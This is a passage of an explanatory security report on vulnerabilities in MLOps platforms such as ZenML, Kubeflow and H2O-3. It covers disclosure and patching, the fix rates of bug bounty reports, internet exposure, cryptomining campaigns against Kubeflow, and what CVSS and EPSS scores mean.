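The most dangerous ZenML account flaw, CVE-2024-25723, did not become public through huntr. The function that activates new accounts accepted an existing username with a new password, so an attacker who knew or guessed a username could take over the account. MITRE's *CVE-2024-25723* (2024) shows that MITRE itself assigned the number and that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw at 8.8. That score assumes the attacker already has a low-level account, but the description mentions only a username. If a username is enough, the score should be 9.8.

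Nobody has publicly established who found the ZenML flaw CVE-2024-25723. ZenML's notice to users, *CVE-2024-25723* (2024), begins "We have identified" and names no outside reporter, and MITRE's record credits nobody. The exploit-tracking page *CVE-2024-25723* (2024) names David Botelho Mariano as the author of a public proof of concept and of a template for detecting vulnerable servers. Mariano may also have reported the flaw, but anyone could have written the proof of concept and the template from the published description.

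The notice is a good one, with a list of vulnerable versions, upgrade instructions and details of where to get help. In it, ZenML says that it had already patched its cloud service. ZenML also fixed three older series of the software, in versions 0.44.4, 0.43.1 and 0.42.2. These patches mattered because moving to the 0.45 series was difficult. According to release notes collected by Safety, a company that scans Python software for vulnerabilities, ZenML withdrew 0.45.0 and 0.45.1 because of faults in converting the database. The series also changed how logins worked, so users had to cancel and reschedule their pipelines by hand. With the patch for 0.44, a team could fix the vulnerability and postpone that work. Users already on 0.45 got no such patch and had to upgrade to 0.46.7.

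ZenML disclosed less when it released those patches. The notes for 0.44.4 mention only "some important fixes", and Safety records almost the same words for 0.42.2. Neither set of notes mentions account takeover. The notice is dated 1 February 2024, when the newest version was already 0.55.2, so the fix in 0.46.7 was several releases old. Users who saw only the release notes could not have known that they needed to update quickly, though a company can have a decent reason to say little, since an announcement also informs attackers.

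This flaw has an unusually high EPSS score. OffSeq's *CVE-2024-25723* (2024) listed a 70.7% chance of exploitation within 30 days as of 26 October 2026, but had no record of any attack.

The other outside finding, from JFrog, concerned ZenML Cloud, ZenML's paid hosting service, since renamed ZenML Pro. Unlike the open-source server in Snyk's note, the cloud service had roles. Each customer had an organisation containing one or more ZenML servers, and a role determined what a user could see or change on each server. JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024) explains that ZenML checked permissions for the organisation and the server separately, but never checked that the server belonged to the organisation. A user who could only view someone else's server could create an administrator role in their own organisation, apply it to that server, and assign it to themselves.

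The new administrator could read the server's stored secrets. JFrog says these might include credentials for a company's model storage, which would let the attacker plant code in the models.

ZenML's *Security Advisory* states that JFrog reported the flaw on 20 April 2024, that ZenML confirmed it the same day, and that every cloud server had the patch by 23 April. It credits Shachar Menashe of JFrog. The flaw received no CVE because it was in a hosted service, so ZenML's CVE record omits both a serious flaw and the company's fastest documented repair.

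### Kubeflow's two proxy flaws

CVE-2023-6570, reported through huntr, is an SSRF flaw in Kubeflow. A Kubeflow cluster is divided into namespaces to separate different teams' work. When a user asked to see a pipeline's output file, the request named the namespace to fetch it from. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-6570* explains that a user could put a web address there instead. Kubeflow then contacted that address, even an internal one, and returned the response to the user.

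Red Hat also warns of account theft. Kubeflow forwarded the user's authentication cookie, so an address controlled by an attacker would receive it. To steal a colleague's cookie, the attacker would presumably have to get them to open a prepared link.

GCVE's *CVE-2023-6570* (2023) lists scores of 7.7 from huntr and 6.5 from NVD. As with the H2O-3 flaw CVE-2023-6016, the two disagreed only on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. Huntr's score is better justified this time, because an SSRF attack uses the vulnerable system to reach others.

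It remains unconfirmed whether and when Kubeflow's maintainers fixed the flaw. Huntr's record, published on 14 December 2023, lists all versions up to "latest" as affected and links only to the huntr report, not to a code change. NVD lists a single affected version, 1.7.0. Red Hat's data, last revised in November 2025, still listed nine affected product entries. A fix may be hard to trace partly because the record names the main Kubeflow project, while the faulty function's address suggests that it belongs to Kubeflow Pipelines, a component with its own version numbers. A fix could therefore exist under a Pipelines version number that readers couldn't find from the record.

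A much worse proxy flaw in Kubeflow Pipelines became public on 28 August 2026, through GitHub rather than huntr, which had by then stopped taking reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) gives it the maximum score of 10. The Pipelines web interface had a built-in proxy that would forward a request to any address the sender named, with no list of approved destinations and no block on internal addresses.

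| | CVE-2023-6570 | CVE-2026-54745 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned through | huntr | GitHub |
| Login needed | Yes | No |
| Effect as scored | Reading data | Reading and changing data, disrupting services |
| CVSS score | 7.7 or 6.5 | 10 |
| Fixed version | None named | Pipelines 2.17.0 |

The important difference is in the second row. Kubeflow operators can turn on a setting that makes the Pipelines interface check users' permissions, but the proxy function lay outside those checks. Operators who had turned the setting on were therefore still exposed to anyone who could reach the interface. The sender also controlled the type and content of the forwarded request, so an attacker could change things on internal services as well as read from them. Possible targets included the Kubernetes controls and the internal service that gives cloud machines their credentials.

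OSV lists all versions before 2.17.0 as affected because nobody has recorded when the flaw first appeared. The proxy function may already have been vulnerable when huntr published the 2023 flaw. If so, a review of every place where Kubeflow fetched an address on a user's behalf could have found the proxy flaw then.

### Triton, Gradio and Lunary

Some of the flaws reported in smaller tools depended on how an operator set up the tool. Triton Inference Server, which serves trained models to other programs, has a startup option that lets an operator switch models without restarting the server. Protect AI reported that an attacker could overwrite files on a Triton server and then run code, but only if the server had been started with this option.

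Besides its SSRF flaw, Gradio had a function that accepted a file path from the visitor. An attacker could alter the path to read any file on the server, including keys for cloud services or remote login. Protect AI advised users of both tools to upgrade.

Lunary, a platform for monitoring applications built on language models, had a flaw more like the one in ZenML Cloud. Several organisations share a Lunary server, and huntr's *Spotlight on acciobugs* describes a failure to control access between users. The code huntr reproduces adds a user to each project in a list. Huntr says the server must strictly validate such requests, since an attacker can bypass any restriction that exists only in the web page. It also says Lunary's team fixed the flaw quickly.

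## Fix rates, exposed servers and evidence of attacks

Lunary's team fixed its flaw quickly, but many of the AI vulnerabilities that huntr published had no fix. *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025) examined 6,427 huntr reports. Developers had fixed 50.5% of the AI vulnerabilities, compared with 99.7% of those in other open-source software. AI reports took an average of 85.7 days to review. Of the AI vulnerabilities with a CVE, 44.4% were missing from NVD, so services that rely on NVD could not warn users about them.

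About 72% of the AI flaws were rated high or critical in severity. Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports*, found the same ratings in about 43% of open-source bug bounty reports. Most of those reports date from before huntr specialised in AI. The most common AI flaw was path traversal (11.3%), followed by faulty access control (7.6%).

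### Why the 99.7% fix rate is a poor benchmark

Ayala and Garcia call their results preliminary, and the comparison has a serious problem. The AI reports come from projects with disclosures between 30 September 2023 and 25 February 2025, after Protect AI had bought huntr, and the other reports from projects with disclosures in the two years before that. Huntr changed its rules in between, so the gap may reflect the rules as well as the software.

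A change in when huntr published reports could explain most of the difference in fix rates between the two periods. Ayala and colleagues note that in the earlier period the public could not see a reported vulnerability until the maintainers had fixed it, and that unreviewed reports generally stayed private. Almost every published report from those years would therefore have a fix, however many unfixed ones remained hidden. Under its later guidelines, huntr scheduled reports for publication after 90 days whether or not a fix existed.

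The same schedule probably affects the 85.7-day average. Review took one to three months for 81.5% of AI reports and less than a month for only about 3%. In the earlier study, about half of the bug bounty reports with CVEs were finished within two weeks. An average so close to 90 days seems to reflect a publication deadline more than how fast maintainers work. AI flaws may be harder to repair, as Ayala and Garcia infer from the slower reviews and lower fix rate, but this comparison can't establish that.

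The study also does not define "fixed". If the researchers relied on huntr's own pages, they would have missed fixes that nobody reported to huntr. For example, the record for CVE-2023-6016 still lists no fixed version, although H2O.ai has turned off the import of Java models by default.

The 50.5% figure, on its own, still indicates that an operator could not assume a published AI flaw had a fix. But it covers all the AI software on huntr, and platforms differ a lot. ZenML has a fixed version for eight of the nine main flaws listed earlier, while several problems in H2O-3 stayed open for months or years.

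Ayala and Garcia attribute the CVEs missing from NVD partly to a halt in NIST's processing in 2024. Huntr's delays may also have contributed. The researchers stopped collecting reports on 25 February 2025, and 23 days later huntr published ten H2O-3 CVEs and at least one for ZenML, all with 2024 identifiers. If huntr's website already showed those identifiers in February, the study would have counted them as missing from NVD. Even a temporary gap matters because attackers can read a public report while users' scanners have no record of the flaw.

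### The same mistakes in different projects

In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether a flaw in one AI project tends to appear in others. They gathered records published since January 2024 from vulnerability databases, vendors' articles and huntr. After removing duplicates, they had 251 vulnerabilities in 18 projects, and 232 of these vulnerabilities had enough detail to compare how an attack begins.

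Among the main patterns, SSRF affected the most projects, with 11 cases in seven projects. Requests that exhaust a server's resources accounted for more cases (16) but affected only four projects. The researchers also found 13 access-control bypasses in four projects and nine cases of unsafe deserialization during model loading in five projects. These four patterns cover 49 of the 232 vulnerabilities.

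SSRF probably recurs because AI software often has to fetch models and data from an address that a user supplies. Each team writes its own code for this, so fixing the flaw in one project doesn't fix it in others. Kubeflow's 2023 SSRF flaw is too old to be in the dataset, but the proxy flaw found in Kubeflow Pipelines in 2026 shows that SSRF can also recur within a single project.

Dong and colleagues give the example of two training tools with the same weakness. LLaMA-Factory let a user choose the location of an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and loaded the file unsafely. The other tool, ms-swift, did the same but passed the location through a system command instead of a direct function call, so a search for copied code would have missed the connection.

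The team then built an AI tool that searches other projects for equivalents of a known vulnerability, and ran it on 20 projects, starting from eight known flaws. This search and a separate case study together found more than 20 new vulnerabilities, 11 of which the affected projects had acknowledged. Both maintainers and attackers of one platform could evidently learn a lot from reports about another.

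### What a count of reachable servers can show

No dated public scan appears to count the H2O-3, ZenML or Kubeflow servers reachable from the internet. The closest is *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), which covers software for running language models. *InferD* (2026), a paper about decoy AI servers, cites a scan of this kind that found 320,102 reachable services across 15 frameworks, many of them without a login. *State of the Internet 2026 Preview*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, also concentrates on newer tools. It names Ollama, Langflow and LiteLLM, among others, but none of the three MLOps platforms.

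A reachable server is not necessarily vulnerable. In the 2025 scan, many services returned a status code meaning that the visitor had to log in or lacked permission. A server may also be running a patched version or be a honeypot. However, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* found that frameworks meant for local use or development often exposed internal functions without a login, while those designed for production were more restrictive. H2O-3 resembles the frameworks for local use when it is started from its jar file.

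A count of servers reachable from the internet would mean something different for each platform. A reachable ZenML server normally shows a login page, so its exposure alone isn't much evidence of a problem. A reachable H2O-3 server is more worrying, because it has no login unless the operator has added one. A Kubeflow login page is ordinary, but a dashboard that opens without a login needs urgent attention. An internet scan would also miss servers on engineers' laptops inside company networks, the case huntr worried about most.

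### Cryptocurrency mining on Kubeflow

Attackers have broken into Kubeflow deployments. The best-documented attacks happened in 2020 and 2021, more than two years before huntr published its Kubeflow flaw, and did not exploit a huntr CVE.

Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) describes the earlier campaign. In April 2020 Microsoft, which monitors thousands of Kubernetes clusters for its cloud customers, noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of them. The image contained a cryptocurrency miner. Most of these clusters also ran Kubeflow, so Microsoft concluded that the attackers had entered through it. Machine learning clusters are attractive for mining because they often have powerful processors.

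By default, people could reach Kubeflow's dashboard only from inside the cluster or through a tunnel. Some users had changed a network setting to expose the dashboard to the internet, probably for convenience. Anyone who found it could then act as a user and start a notebook server from an image of their choice, or run code in an ordinary notebook, whose default permissions allowed it to start more containers.

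A year later, the attackers were harder to spot. Weizman (2021), a Microsoft engineer, reports in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* that they used unmodified images of TensorFlow, a common machine learning library, from its official account. Such images look normal on a machine learning cluster. The attackers created pipelines through exposed dashboards to run mining software in containers made from these images. The containers started on many clusters at the same time, which suggests that the attackers had scanned the internet beforehand and kept a list of targets. The campaign was still compromising new clusters when Weizman described it on 8 June 2021.

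In both campaigns, misconfiguration let the attackers in. Neither account mentions a software flaw, and the main advice is to take the dashboard off the internet or require a login, not to install an update. JFrog might still count a dashboard without a login as a software flaw, but Kubeflow's operators had to override a safe default first, whereas H2O-3's jar file has an unsafe default. According to *InferD*, attackers also exploited Ray's cluster interface, which has no login either.

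### Attempts to exploit the huntr CVEs

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* (KEV) lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It does not include two of the most serious H2O-3 flaws from 2023. GCVE's record marked CVE-2023-6038, the file-reading flaw, as not in KEV in July 2026, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-6016* marks the code execution flaw the same way. An older copy of KEV with 1,371 entries includes no ZenML flaws, but one may have been added since, as the catalogue had grown to 1,726 entries by September 2026. Whether KEV includes any Kubeflow flaws is unconfirmed.

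The Shadowserver Foundation, which monitors internet attacks, has detected attempts to exploit CVE-2023-6038 using honeypots, decoy servers that record what visitors try to do. The honeypots first detected attempts on 10 January 2024, eight weeks after the flaw was published, and were still detecting them on 22 July 2026, when they recorded 30 connections. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-6038* shows that the security company VulnCheck had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities by 22 January 2024.

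These attempts do not prove that anyone lost data. A honeypot has no real files to steal, and Shadowserver rates its confidence in the evidence at only 70%. Nuclei, a popular scanning tool, includes a test for the flaw, so some of the requests may have come from researchers or companies checking for vulnerable servers. Still, an H2O-3 server exposed to the internet could have received the same requests, and would have answered them if it was unprotected.

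There seems to be no public account of a confirmed break-in through any of the huntr CVEs in H2O-3, ZenML or Kubeflow. The evidence of attacks is clearer for MLflow, an experiment-tracking platform. In August 2026 attackers began using an MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, within hours of its receiving a CVE identifier. They were stealing cloud credentials, according to the security company watchTowr, cited by SecurityWeek. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 19 August, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

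### High severity, low predicted exploitation

Several CVEs reported through huntr have a CVSS score above 9 but an EPSS score below 1%. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6544* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.8 and a 0.92% chance of exploitation within 30 days for the double-encoding bypass in H2O-3's database import. The table compares this flaw with others. Most of the EPSS scores come from GCVE, and one from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

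| CVE | Platform | CVSS score | EPSS score | Date of EPSS score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-6016 | H2O-3 | 10 or 9.8 | 30.6% | 4 November 2026 | GCVE |
| CVE-2023-6038 | H2O-3 | 9.3 or 7.5 | 4.3% | 24 July 2026 | GCVE |
| CVE-2024-10553 | H2O-3 | 9.8 | 3.7% | Undated | Shodan |
| CVE-2025-6544 | H2O-3 | 9.8 | 0.92% | 25 October 2026 | GCVE |
| CVE-2024-5986 | H2O-3 | 9.1 | 0.14% | 24 April 2026 | GCVE |
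| CVE-2023-6570 | Kubeflow | 7.7 or 6.5 | 0.6% | 22 September 2026 | GCVE |

The scores do not contradict each other, because one measures severity and the other measures likelihood. A monthly chance of 0.92% would come to about 10% over a year if it stayed the same and each month were independent. The 0.92% score was higher than those of about 60% of all CVEs.

Neither measure is very exact. Where the table gives two CVSS scores, huntr's comes first and NVD's second. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared huntr's and NVD's severity ratings for four reports and found that they disagreed on three, with neither consistently higher. Four reports are too few to estimate how often the ratings disagree, but there are more examples in H2O-3 and Kubeflow.

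EPSS scores can change sharply even when the flaw doesn't. CVE-2023-6016 scored 68.2% in April 2026, more than twice its November score, though it was in the top 2% of CVEs on both dates. Exploit Intel lists CVE-2023-6038 at 63%, while GCVE's July record lists it at 4.3%. An operator could reasonably use EPSS to decide which flaw to fix first, but the percentage isn't a precise forecast.

The low scores may mean that few attacks occur. Some of the H2O-3 flaws require conditions that many servers may not meet, such as a particular database driver. Attackers who want computing power also don't need a software flaw if they can find an open dashboard, as the Kubeflow miners did. The MLflow attacks show that security companies can notice exploitation of an MLOps platform quickly, so the lack of similar reports about H2O-3 is somewhat reassuring.

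Or attacks may be happening that few people would notice. Honeypots sit on the public internet, so they can't detect an intruder moving between machines inside a company. Cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of computing power and may eventually draw attention, but an intruder can copy a model or a cloud key without disrupting anything. Official assessments can also lag behind the evidence. In August 2024, CISA recorded only a proof of concept for CVE-2023-6038, seven months after Shadowserver's honeypots had first detected attempts to exploit it.

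Known attacks provide a rough check on EPSS. According to GCVE's *KEV catalogs*, 65 of the 1,726 vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, or 4%, had an EPSS score below 1% in September 2026, and half had a score of at least 50%. A low score is some evidence against exploitation. But these scores were calculated after the attacks became known, which may have raised them, and the catalogue omits attacks that nobody noticed. The low scores are stronger evidence about H2O-3 servers on the open internet than about those inside company networks, where an attack is less likely to leave a public trace.
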